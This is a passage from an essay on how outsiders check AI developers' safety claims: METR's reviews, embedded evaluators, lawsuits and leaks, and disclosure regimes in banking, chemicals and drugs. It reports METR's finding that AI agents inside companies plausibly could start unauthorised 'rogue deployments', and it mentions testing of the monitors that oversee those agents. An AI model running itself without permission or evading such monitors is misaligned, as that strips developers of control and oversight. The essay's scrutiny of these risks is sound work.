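This reliance on public experience is a problem when only the developer's staff are using a model. With no public record to draw on, reviewers would have to depend much more on the company's own evidence, which METR found inadequate in this case. The review was also slow. It came out on 8 May, a month after Anthropic announced the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, and METR's conclusions did not apply to that model.

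### One review of four companies

In February and March 2026, METR tried a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. The companies let METR test models they were using internally, read the models' written reasoning, and see unpublished evidence about how the companies control AI agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. According to METR's announcement, reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could then decide which unpublished evidence METR could disclose in its public report, but had no editorial control.

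METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's permission. METR thought the agents could not yet make these deployments hard to shut down, but expected this to become more plausible within months. METR said it had more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier projects of this kind.

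The arrangement solves part of the veto problem, because a company could withhold facts but not soften the conclusion. But METR's conclusion is about internal agents in general, so it doesn't help a regulator or customer decide which of the four companies to worry about. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026, which depends on the companies agreeing to take part again.

### Can readers rely on reviewers the company lets in?

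Anthropic chose to give METR access and could stop. Reviewers who want to be invited back therefore have a reason to soften their criticism, and companies have a reason to prefer reviewers who do. Nothing public shows that this affected METR's conclusions, and METR was willing to point out that Anthropic had miscounted its own survey. But METR has agreed with the main conclusion each time, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a reviewer really agrees or is reluctant to lose access.

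Other people would notice if a review disappeared, which is a partial safeguard. While METR was still reviewing the sabotage risk report and the section on automated research, Anthropic let it say so publicly. If Anthropic had vetoed either review, journalists could have asked what happened to it. METR's *Updates* page lists its publications by date, including reviews of two sections of the August risk report, which came out on 20 October and 5 November. If Anthropic's next risk report has no such review, anyone can see that it is missing, but they will not know why.

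Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested a review by the time the August report appeared. Only a law could give outsiders a right of access that a company could not withdraw, as Illinois's audit requirement will from 2028.

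Readers must also trust METR's summary of what it saw. METR makes this easier by stating how many passages Anthropic removed, whether Anthropic's reasons for removing them were accurate, and whether their contents changed METR's mind. For the sabotage risk report, METR said the redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions, so a reader who trusts METR need not worry that they hide a decisive fact.

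The statement covers only the marked redactions, though. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published the other information it supplied in private messages, including explanations that led METR to withdraw several criticisms. METR also cannot publish Anthropic's answers to the 2025 list of assumptions. For the staff survey, METR saw only Anthropic's summaries of its conversations with the five employees, and readers have only METR's account of those summaries.

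Evaluators placed inside a company depend less on its written answers, because they can test its systems themselves. In early 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, working "from inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems". A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both times, the evaluators found weaknesses that were new to the company. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised closer access this autumn may be able to do more of this testing.

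Outside reviewers still need the developer's permission to do their work. Those who use a company's tools and channels for months may also come to share its assumptions. Reviewers also need their own security, because anyone who holds confidential material is a target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026 and believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

These evaluators mostly assess what could go wrong. In July METR also proposed letting independent researchers investigate after an AI agent has seriously violated its operators' intentions, and set out what access the researchers would need and how they should share their findings. Such investigations would help show what has already gone wrong, which is the question developers are least willing to answer.

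Anthropic has given itself until 15 December to publish a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who would pay them, what they could see and how to protect their independence.

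## Internal documents released by courts and leaks

Outside reviewers read what a developer agrees to show them, but an opponent in a lawsuit can demand a company's files without its consent, and a leaker can copy them. Both routes give outsiders documents that staff wrote for each other, not for investors or regulators. The best-known examples come from tobacco and oil companies, and there are now several from the AI industry.

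### How a lawsuit opens a company's files

During discovery in a US civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, as long as the burden is proportionate to what is at stake. A company's lawyers search its emails, chat messages and notes for the requested documents and hand them over, except for confidential communications with its legal advisers. Each side can also question witnesses under oath before the trial, in depositions. Companies outside the case can receive subpoenas too, which is how a dispute between the Justice Department and Google revealed OpenAI's plans for ChatGPT.

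During discovery, a protective order usually lets a company mark files as confidential, so that only the lawyers, their experts and the court can read them. A file normally becomes public only when someone attaches it to a court filing or uses it at trial, and even then the company can ask the judge to seal it. In California's federal courts, embarrassment is not enough to seal material that bears on the main issues of a case, and the company generally needs a compelling reason, such as a trade secret.

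In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, the public got a redacted version of OpenAI's (2025) motion asking the judge to rule in its favour without a trial. The trial was far more open. *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, required the lawyers to publish each day's exhibits by 3 p.m., although the parties were still negotiating over what to seal among Microsoft's proprietary documents. The court's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) rejected most of the requests to seal evidence about Musk and let him black out one sentence. The court's *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026) announced a live audio stream of the later sessions that anyone could listen to.

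Most lawsuits settle before the internal documents become public, and the documents then usually stay with the lawyers. In the tobacco cases of the 1990s, however, the states made publication a condition of settling.

### The tobacco archives

Minnesota sued the main cigarette manufacturers in 1994, and its lawyers obtained tens of millions of pages of company documents. The companies claimed legal privilege over many of the most sensitive documents, but the court ordered them to release about 39,000 of these because privilege does not protect communications that further a crime or fraud. When the case settled in May 1998, the companies agreed to keep the documents open to the public in depositories in Minneapolis and Guildford, England. In November they settled with 46 other states and agreed to put documents from those cases online at their own expense. The University of California, San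 Francisco, now hosts the collection, which has grown to more than 14 million documents.

One of the released documents is a 1963 memo by Addison Yeaman, general counsel of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. Yeaman wrote that "nicotine is addictive" and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

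The memo leaked that same year. Merrell Williams, a paralegal, had copied thousands of pages while working for a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson. A few unlucky sentences in a leak of that size can make a company look bad, and Brown & Williamson could have called the memo one lawyer's opinion. That became much harder to argue once researchers could read what scientists and managers across the industry had written about nicotine over several decades.

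The archive also contains findings that nobody had picked out for a trial. Schick and Glantz (2005), in *Philip Morris toxicological experiments with fresh sidestream smoke*, reconstructed animal experiments that Philip Morris had run in the 1980s and never published. The experiments showed that, per gram, smoke from the burning end of a cigarette was about four times as toxic as the smoke a smoker inhales. For years Philip Morris had publicly disputed that other people's smoke was harmful. Schick and Glantz found the experiments because they could search the collection with their own question in mind, instead of being limited to a few hundred trial exhibits.

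### Exxon's climate research

Exxon's internal research on climate change became public mostly through journalists, who in 2015 published documents they had found in archives and obtained from former employees. ExxonMobil accused the journalists of quoting selectively, posted some of the documents itself, and invited the public to read them all.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) compares the company's internal documents with its public statements. It classifies 187 documents, including 32 internal ones and 36 advertorials (paid opinion pieces in newspapers), by whether they treated climate change as real and caused by humans. Of the internal documents that took a position, 80% did. Only 12% of the advertorials did, and 81% expressed doubt.

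A second study, *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023), compared the projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method, 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate. On average, the scientists projected about 0.2°C of warming per decade, similar to the projections of academic and government researchers. Meanwhile, in 2000, ExxonMobil ran an advertorial on global warming titled "Unsettled Science".

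ExxonMobil called the first study "inaccurate and preposterous" and said that activists had paid for it. It also objected that the study treated Exxon and Mobil as one company, although they merged only in 1999, so some of the comparison was between Exxon's research and Mobil's advertising. The funding doesn't affect whether the count is right, but the merger matters because Mobil's advertisements cannot show that Exxon contradicted itself. Supran and Oreskes published an addendum in 2020 with more advertorials and concluded that Exxon and Mobil had each misled the public. In response to the 2023 study, the company said that people who claim "Exxon knew" are wrong and pointed to a New York judge's 2019 ruling in its favour. That case was about whether ExxonMobil had misled investors over how it accounted for the future cost of climate rules, so the ruling does not refute the study.

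The method could also work for AI developers. It needs internal and public statements on the same question and a rule for classifying both, so that the result does not depend on a few striking quotations. Outsiders currently have too few of the developers' internal forecasts to try it.

### The founding promises in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it about $38 million, and sued it in August 2024, arguing that its leaders had taken his donations for a charity and then turned the charity into a business. *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in January 2026, is the fullest public account of the evidence from before the trial.

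The founders agreed in 2015 that "safety should be a first-class requirement" and that a foundation would own the technology. By 2017 they doubted that donations could pay for the technology. That September, Musk told the others to do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and threatened to stop funding it unless they committed to staying. Sam Altman answered the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

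Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept private notes, which Musk's lawyers obtained in discovery. In November 2017, after he and Altman had reassured Musk, he wrote that he and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, "truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a public purpose. He also wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie", and that taking the nonprofit from Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". In another note, he asked what would get him to $1 billion. Fortune (2026) called the notes the most damaging evidence that Musk had been misled when he donated, and the judge quoted them at length when she sent the case to trial.

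The exhibits also added details about OpenAI's corporate structure. When OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it told the public that investors' returns would be capped and that its mission would come first. In a deposition, a witness speaking for the company put the cap "north of $250 billion". The nonprofit would share in residual returns only after that. OpenAI had also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the subsidiary. Microsoft's first $1 billion investment entitled it to up to $20 billion in profits.

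Some people at Microsoft had anticipated the difficulty. In March 2018, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?"

An exhibit from 2022 lists removing the nonprofit "from formal control" among the aims of a planned restructuring. OpenAI now says the nonprofit controls the company, so by its own account it did not carry out that part of the plan. Someone who read the document at the time would have learned something about what Altman wanted, but would have wrongly predicted that the nonprofit would lose control.

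### What the quotations left out

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) answered Musk's filings by printing longer passages beside the lines his lawyers had quoted. The passage that helps Musk's case least comes from notes of a September 2017 call. His lawyers had cited his words as evidence that he wanted to keep the nonprofit form, writing that he insisted OpenAI remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". In the notes, he was asking how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and a B-corp or an ordinary company. The judge also wrote in the January order that Musk insisted OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor", apparently on the basis of the same notes. Anyone who relied on the order alone would have missed that he was willing to change the legal form.

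OpenAI's explanation of Brockman's notes is less convincing. OpenAI says that Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to the nonprofit on specific terms, including two more board seats for Musk and a promise not to quit for a time, and that Brockman was explaining to himself why they could not honestly accept. The longer passage partly supports this, since he went on to draft an honest statement about their fundraising concerns. But he also predicted that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end", and the added context does little to soften that.

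OpenAI was also selective. It called the post "just a few examples", and it keeps a separate web page about Musk that it says "collects the facts and key events". Readers who want neither side's selection have to go through the exhibits themselves. A PC Gamer writer did so and noticed that Musk had cut his donations sharply in 2017.

### What the case revealed about safety decisions

Testimony on safety was mostly about whether people trusted Altman. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for OpenAI's independent directors before they dismissed Altman in 2023. In it he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He testified that much of his evidence had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, so the memo is a weaker source on events he did not witness.

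*Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (Axios, 2026) reports that the central fight at the trial was over whether either man would put safety ahead of money and control. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Altman described himself this way on the stand and said he found it hard even to understand the idea that OpenAI had tried to "steal a charity". Brockman had used a similar phrase in 2017, writing that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk.

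The judge kept several safety documents from the jury under the rules of evidence. OpenAI's witnesses could say that the company had consulted lawyers about Altman's dismissal, but not that a prominent law firm had investigated it independently. The judge also excluded OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general, which lets the company's safety committee halt a release. Stuart Russell, Musk's expert on AI safety, could testify that AI carries substantial risks and that companies have strong incentives to pursue it anyway. He could not testify that the risks might become catastrophic, because he relied on other people's probabilities, and he had offered no opinion on OpenAI's own safety practices.

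These rulings seem a reasonable way to be fair to both sides, but they meant that the trial record would not be a full account of how OpenAI handles safety. Musk was suing over a charity, and his lawyers gathered evidence for that case.

### How the case ended

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. They did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). According to DW, she said that substantial evidence supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS.

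Some of the released documents are consistent with that result. Altman sent Musk draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk replied to neither. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. His co-founders argued that he had known of their plans all along.

The public therefore has the notes but no court's judgement on what they prove. *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports no "smoking-gun" document after two weeks of testimony. That seems fair, because the notes show that two founders privately preferred a for-profit company while assuring Musk that they supported the nonprofit, but not that they had already decided to create a for-profit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how texts between Altman and a former executive became memes, which suggests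 that many people remembered the embarrassing parts better than the profit cap.

### Meta's chatbot guidelines

A leak can reveal a policy while it is still in force. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, offer false medical info*, based on an internal document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour when building and training Meta's chatbots. The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to produce false information as long as it said the information was false. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

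Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It said that, after Reuters asked about them earlier that month, it had removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt or role-play romantically with children. It called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. It had not yet revised other passages Reuters had raised, and it declined to show Reuters the new version. Two weeks later, Meta announced it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers.

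The passages seem unlikely to have been simply a mistake, given how many departments had approved them. The document sets out what was acceptable, so it does not show how often chatbots actually behaved this way with children. The leak led Meta to drop the worst rule within weeks, before most people had heard of it, but outsiders can do little to check the company's account of what replaced it.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power

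In July 2023 OpenAI started a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the following four years. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute.

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, after both its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute". Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that its allocation never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One said the trouble began in the team's first days, not after Altman's dismissal as the others said. OpenAI did not respond to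 Kahn's questions.

Six people agree on the main point, which is strong evidence that the team was short of computing power. Their agreement is weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, because nobody had settled what the promise meant. One of Kahn's sources said the team was never told whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or most of the total at the end.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing capacity by July 2023 and its supply then tripled every year. The work would get 20 units a year if the pledge meant 20% of the original capacity annually, or 5 units if it meant 5%. By July 2025 OpenAI would have 900 units, so the pledge would amount to either 2.2% or 0.6% of its capacity. OpenAI could have kept its promise by providing either amount, though both are far below what most people presumably understood by "20%".

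No public document could settle the question. OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had secured by July 2023, how it divided that power, or which projects outside the team counted. The four years end in July 2027, so on the most generous reading the deadline has not passed. Someone with the company's quarterly allocation records could probably work out in an afternoon how much the team received, but would still have to decide what counted as work on the problem.

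In Musk's lawsuit, his lawyers wanted to use posts that a former OpenAI executive had published on 17 May 2024 about his reasons for leaving, but the judge excluded them as hearsay. The order does not name the executive, though the date matches Leike's posts.

### How far to trust documents that companies did not mean to publish

These documents are worth taking seriously mainly because people tend to write more freely when they expect only colleagues to read what they write. Brockman would not have put his doubts about honesty into a press release, and no company would choose to publish Meta's rule on children. However, staff can write less if they know that a court may read their messages, and internal documents do not always reflect what their authors sincerely believe. Yeaman was giving legal advice, Sutskever was building a case against Altman, and Brockman was thinking aloud on a bad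 day.

How soon a document comes out also affects what anyone can do with it.

| Document | Written | Public | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown & Williamson's memo on nicotine | 1963 | 1994 | Leak by a paralegal |
| Exxon's first warming projections | From 1977 | 2015 | Archives and former employees |
| Brockman's notes | 2017 | By January 2026 | Discovery by Musk's lawyers |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT strategy | December 2024 | 2025 | Discovery in the Google case |
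| Meta's chatbot guidelines | In force in 2025 | August 2025 | Leak to Reuters |

The last two rows show that the long delays are not inevitable. But an AI developer can release several models in a year, so even eight months may be too late to influence the decision a document describes. Brockman's notes became public after OpenAI had finished the restructuring they relate to.

Selection is probably the more serious problem. Leakers choose what to copy, journalists choose what to print, and lawyers choose what helps their clients. In a lawsuit, at least, the other side can answer with the surrounding text, as OpenAI did within days. Meta could have done the same by publishing its guidelines in full, and its choice not to is a reason to doubt that the context would have helped it. The tobacco archive is still the best model, because it is large enough for researchers to check whether a quotation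 is typical.

Lawsuits also disclose documents only on subjects that somebody can sue over. Musk could bring his case because he had donated money, and even then OpenAI argued that a donor had no right to enforce the charity's purpose. The researchers who lost their computing power, or a member of the public who had relied on the 20% pledge, would have found it much harder to bring a legal claim.

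California can sue on broader grounds, and its November case against OpenAI is about how the company tested and contained its agents. Discovery could therefore reach the internal safety decisions that Musk's case mostly did not cover. A judge can also order OpenAI to produce more documents than it gave the state in response to subpoenas. If the two sides settle first, the public may see few of these documents unless the state insists on publication, as Minnesota did in 1998.

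## Filed safety plans in banking, chemicals and medicines

Lawsuits and leaks usually reveal a company's plans after the company has acted on them. In banking, chemicals and medicines, regulators require companies to submit plans or evidence in advance. These regulators have tried several ways of sharing this information with the public. They have a much longer record than California, which has collected confidential summaries under SB 53 for less than a year.

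| Filing | Main recipient | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| A large US bank's living will | Federal Reserve and FDIC | A short public section and the regulators' feedback letters |
| A US chemical plant's risk management plan | Environmental Protection Agency | Most of the plan on request, and the worst-case scenarios in supervised reading rooms |
| A drug maker's clinical study reports | European Medicines Agency | The reports for some medicines, with redactions |

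### What a large bank files

During the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the US government put hundreds of billions of dollars into large banks. Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which makes such banks plan for their own failure. In these plans, commonly called living wills, a bank explains how it could go through bankruptcy quickly without a rescue and without bringing down other institutions. It sends the plan to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks.

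In 2015, six of the eight most important US banks proposed the same method, in which only the parent company would go bankrupt and the subsidiaries that hold deposits and trade in markets would stay open. If the main subsidiary lost $20 billion, the parent would pass it $20 billion and then file for bankruptcy, so the parent's shareholders and lenders would bear the loss and depositors could still reach their money. The method fails if the parent doesn't have $20 billion to spare, or if a foreign regulator holds on to a local subsidiary's assets to protect local depositors. Anyone judging the plan therefore needs to know where the money is and who else has a claim on it.

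Most of that detail is in the confidential part, which reportedly runs to tens of thousands of pages at the largest banks. The public parts of the eight banks' 2015 plans ran from 30 to 102 pages. Bright, Glasserman and colleagues (2016) examined them in *What Can We Learn from Publicly Available Data in Banks' Living Wills?*, a study for a research office in the US Treasury. The banks had to name their main subsidiaries, summarise their finances and describe their strategy, but they had broad discretion over how much to say. Citigroup, for example, operated in 100 jurisdictions but named only two foreign supervisors. Bright and colleagues concluded that the public parts contained too little information to show whether the banks could go through bankruptcy without extraordinary government support.

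The public parts did show that the banks had hardly reduced the number of business lines and important subsidiaries they reported. In the same documents, though, at least nine of the 11 largest filers described steps to simplify themselves, such as closing businesses or merging legal entities, according to *Resolution Plans* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Both accounts may be right, because the 2015 plans mostly described the banks as they stood at the end of 2014 and some of the changes were still under way.

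Regulators never made clear what they wanted the public to do with these documents. Carmassi and Herring, who analysed the first public sections in 2013, found regulators "remarkably vague" about it. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, argued in *Breathing Life Into Living Wills* that regulators should publish much more about the purposes of the process and the criteria they used.

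### The verdicts of April 2016

The public parts of the largest filers' 2015 plans generally stated or implied that the plans would work without taxpayers' money. But nine months later, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly found that the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo were "not credible" or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy (Federal Reserve, *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans*, 2016). The FDIC alone rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and the Federal Reserve alone rejected Morgan Stanley's. Neither rejected Citigroup's, although both found weaknesses in it.

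The Federal Reserve published its letters to all eight banks, including the problems and the required fixes. The five banks whose plans both agencies had rejected had until 1 October to comply. If they missed the deadline, the agencies could make them hold more capital or restrict their growth, and after two more years could force them to sell parts of the business. Four banks fixed their plans, but Wells Fargo did not, and the agencies restricted some of its activities, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016).

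The public learned from these letters whether people who had read a bank's whole plan believed it, which no bank would have put in its own public section. Outsiders still could not check the verdicts. GAO criticised the regulators that month for not disclosing all their criteria, and officials answered that explaining how they applied them could reveal confidential information about the banks. The agencies did publish a general account of their method alongside the letters, the Federal Reserve's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)* (2016).

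Regulators have since found fewer problems. According to GAO's *Financial Company Bankruptcies*, most of the weaknesses they identified up to 2023 were in plans from 2013 to 2015. The banks may have written better plans or the reviewers may have become more lenient, and outsiders cannot tell which from the public sections. In late September 2026 the agencies released another set of letters, which the Federal Reserve announced in *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations* (2026). Sanneh (2026), in *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will*, reports that the agencies doubted American Express's plan was feasible but did not formally cite any of the 15 companies for deficiencies. Because the letters are public, anyone can ask why this doubt had no formal consequence.

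About half of the larger filers and other specialists whom GAO interviewed did not think a bank could follow its plan step by step in a real failure, since the cause would probably differ from the one the plan assumed. Most of them still thought that planning had left the banks better prepared, or could make the financial system safer. One bankruptcy lawyer said it had forced companies to think comprehensively about their own failure for the first time.

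### Silicon Valley Bank's plan

Silicon Valley Bank had $209 billion in assets when it failed on 10 March 2023. Three months earlier, it had filed a plan under a separate FDIC rule for large banks that take insured deposits. These plans also had a public and a confidential part, and FDIC (2023) announced the release of that round's 21 public parts on 4 January.

The FDIC got little use out of the confidential part. *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024), a report by the agency's Office of Inspector General, explains why. A first review took about four months, so the FDIC had not finished reading the plan or given the bank any feedback. The plan was the bank's first and had large gaps. It did not list possible buyers for the whole bank, say how much cash the bank would need, or explain how it would communicate in a crisis. The FDIC division that handles failed banks got access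 to the plan on 9 March, the day the agency learned that the bank might fail. The FDIC's model timetable allowed up to 90 days for the last stage of preparation, but the agency had only one day.

The plan was also late because the FDIC suspended these filings in November 2018 while it considered changing the rule. The Inspector General's staff estimate that without that pause, Silicon Valley Bank would probably have filed in 2019, which would have left time for feedback and a second version. Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, never filed because its first plan was not due until June.

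First Republic Bank had filed the third version of its plan in December 2022, and the FDIC sold the bank on the day it failed, 1 May 2023. The government ran the other two banks for a period before the FDIC found buyers. But the FDIC also had about seven weeks to watch First Republic decline, and that extra time may have mattered more than the bank's better plan.

People drew opposite conclusions from these failures. The Inspector General's staff wanted more complete plans and enough people to read them. The American Banker opinion article *Bank resolution planning should promote preparedness not paperwork* argues that the FDIC had probably gathered too much information. The FDIC's current chairman, Travis Hill, thinks a failed bank should ideally be sold over a weekend. In *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*, Hill (2025) therefore stressed a bank's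 ability to quickly assemble an online archive for bidders, and dismissed much of the plans' old content as "speculative analysis about hypothetical failure scenarios".

The FDIC's *Resolution Plans Required for Insured Depository Institutions* (2024) strengthened the rule, but the agency waived parts of it in 2025 and proposed loosening it much further in June 2026. Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026) explains that the proposal would remove the public section, the test of whether a plan is credible and more than half of the required content. Banks with less than $100 billion in assets would no longer have to file, which would exempt 16 of the 48 banks now covered. The FDIC took comments until 31 August, according to Orrick's *FDIC proposes assessment and resolution submission changes for insured depository institutions*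 (2026). The proposal does not apply to the Dodd-Frank living wills, which have their own rule.

Silicon Valley Bank's failure supports asking for shorter filings that staff can use at a day's notice, but it does not clearly support dropping the public section. The FDIC had trouble in March 2023 because its own staff had not absorbed the confidential part in time, and nothing in the Inspector General's account suggests that the public part hindered them.

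### Worst-case scenarios at chemical plants

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, many of whom had not known what the plant contained. Congress later required American plants to tell the government, and to some extent their neighbours, what chemicals they could release. A 1990 amendment to the Clean Air Act requires plants that hold more than a set amount of certain dangerous chemicals to file a risk management plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The first plans were due in June 1999. About 12,000 plants now file these plans and must update them at least every five years.

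In the plan, the company describes how it prevents accidents, how it would respond to one, and what serious accidents it has had in the past five years. It also has to calculate a worst case using assumptions the EPA sets. For a toxic gas, it assumes everything in the largest tank escapes within ten minutes, in still weather that keeps the gas concentrated. It cannot count on any safety device that needs power or a person to operate it. The company then works out how far the gas would travel before it became too dilute to cause serious harm, draws a circle of that radius around the plant, and counts the people who live inside.

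In the early years of the programme, the EPA counted 123 plants with more than a million people inside the circle. A single release would reach only some of them, because a gas cloud drifts downwind and never fills the circle. If 1.2 million people lived evenly spread around a plant and the gas drifted across a 30-degree wedge, it would reach about 100,000 of them. The population inside the circle is more useful for comparing which of two plants endangers more people, because every company has to use the same assumptions and can't make its plant look safer by choosing a milder accident.

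The fixed method covers only the chemicals on the EPA's list. In April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser company in West, Texas, set off an explosion of ammonium nitrate that killed 15 people. The company had filed a risk management plan for a different chemical, ammonia, and journalists who obtained the plan found that its worst case was a ten-minute gas leak. The company had told the EPA that the ammonia posed no risk of fire or explosion. Ammonium nitrate was not on the list, so people reading the plan would not have learned about the danger that destroyed part of the town.

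### The 1999 law and the reading rooms

The EPA originally intended to publish the plans online, including the worst-case scenarios. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that terrorists could sort a national database by the number of people at risk and pick their targets. Community and environmental groups answered that the danger came from the chemicals, and that residents could not press a company to store less of a chemical they did not know about.

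Congress settled the dispute in August 1999 with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act. The act exempted the worst-case sections from freedom-of-information requests for a year. It also ordered the Justice Department to assess the risk of terrorism and the EPA to assess the benefits of disclosure. The two agencies then wrote permanent rules.

Since 2000, anyone with government-issued identification has been able to read the worst-case sections on paper in federal reading rooms. There must be at least 50 of these rooms across the country. Visitors can take notes but can't make copies. They can read the sections for up to ten plants a month, regardless of location, and for all the plants that could affect the area where they live or work. Officials who release the documents improperly can face criminal fines. A company can publish its own worst case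 at any time, and the 1999 law required most plants to summarise theirs at a public meeting.

The rules make it easy to look up a nearby plant but nearly impossible to compile a national list. At ten plans a month, one person would need a hundred years to read all of the about 12,000 plans. This limit may keep terrorists from compiling a list, but it also stops researchers from checking whether, say, plants in poorer neighbourhoods report larger danger zones, although the government may give qualified researchers fuller access. The rules offer less protection against someone who wants only one target, since a plant with large chlorine tanks is hard to hide.

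The rest of each plan is public, but how easily people can get it has depended on the administration in power. The EPA took these less sensitive sections off its website after the attacks of September 2001, and outside groups obtained them on request and reposted them. In 2024 the agency launched an online tool for looking up plants. It also adopted a stricter rule, which gave people within six miles of a plant the right to request safety information and required outside audits after some accidents. In March 2025, under a new administration, the EPA announced that it would reconsider the rule, and it removed the online tool the following month. It has since been working to withdraw many of the 2024 additions. It cannot abolish the plans or the reading rooms, because an act of Congress requires both.

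### Tamiflu and the unpublished trials

To sell a new medicine, a company has to give regulators much more than a plan. It submits the evidence from its trials, including clinical study reports, which describe each trial's design, methods and results and can run to thousands of pages. Doctors usually see only journal articles of perhaps ten pages, and some trials never appear in a journal.

The influenza drug oseltamivir, which the Swiss company Roche sells as Tamiflu, is an example of how much information can get lost. Governments stockpiled it in case of a pandemic, hoping it would keep people out of hospital as well as shorten their symptoms. The United States spent more than $1.3 billion on influenza antivirals, and Britain spent £424 million on Tamiflu alone.

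Much of the support for that hope came from a 2003 article by Kaiser and colleagues, some of whom worked for Roche. They pooled ten trials that Roche had sponsored and reported that the drug cut complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia by 55% among infected patients, and hospital admissions by 59%. Only two of the ten trials had been published in full in journals, so most readers could not check the calculation.

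Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, relied on this article in its own favourable review. In July 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out in a comment on the review that the reviewers had never seen most of the underlying data. The Cochrane team, led by Tom Jefferson, asked the article's authors for the data, and they referred the team to Roche. Roche offered access if the reviewers signed a confidentiality agreement that would also have barred them from disclosing its existence. The reviewers refused, and in December 2009 they published a new version of the review, in which they no longer accepted that the drug reduced complications.

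Roche then promised to release the full study reports but for more than three years supplied only parts of them. The reviewers turned to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which had approved the drug for the EU. The agency had long treated such reports as confidential, but it changed its approach in 2010 after the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints against EU institutions, criticised it in a case about diet pills. It gave the reviewers tens of thousands of pages but did not hold complete reports for all the trials. Roche released the full reports in 2013, after a public campaign by the medical journal *BMJ*.

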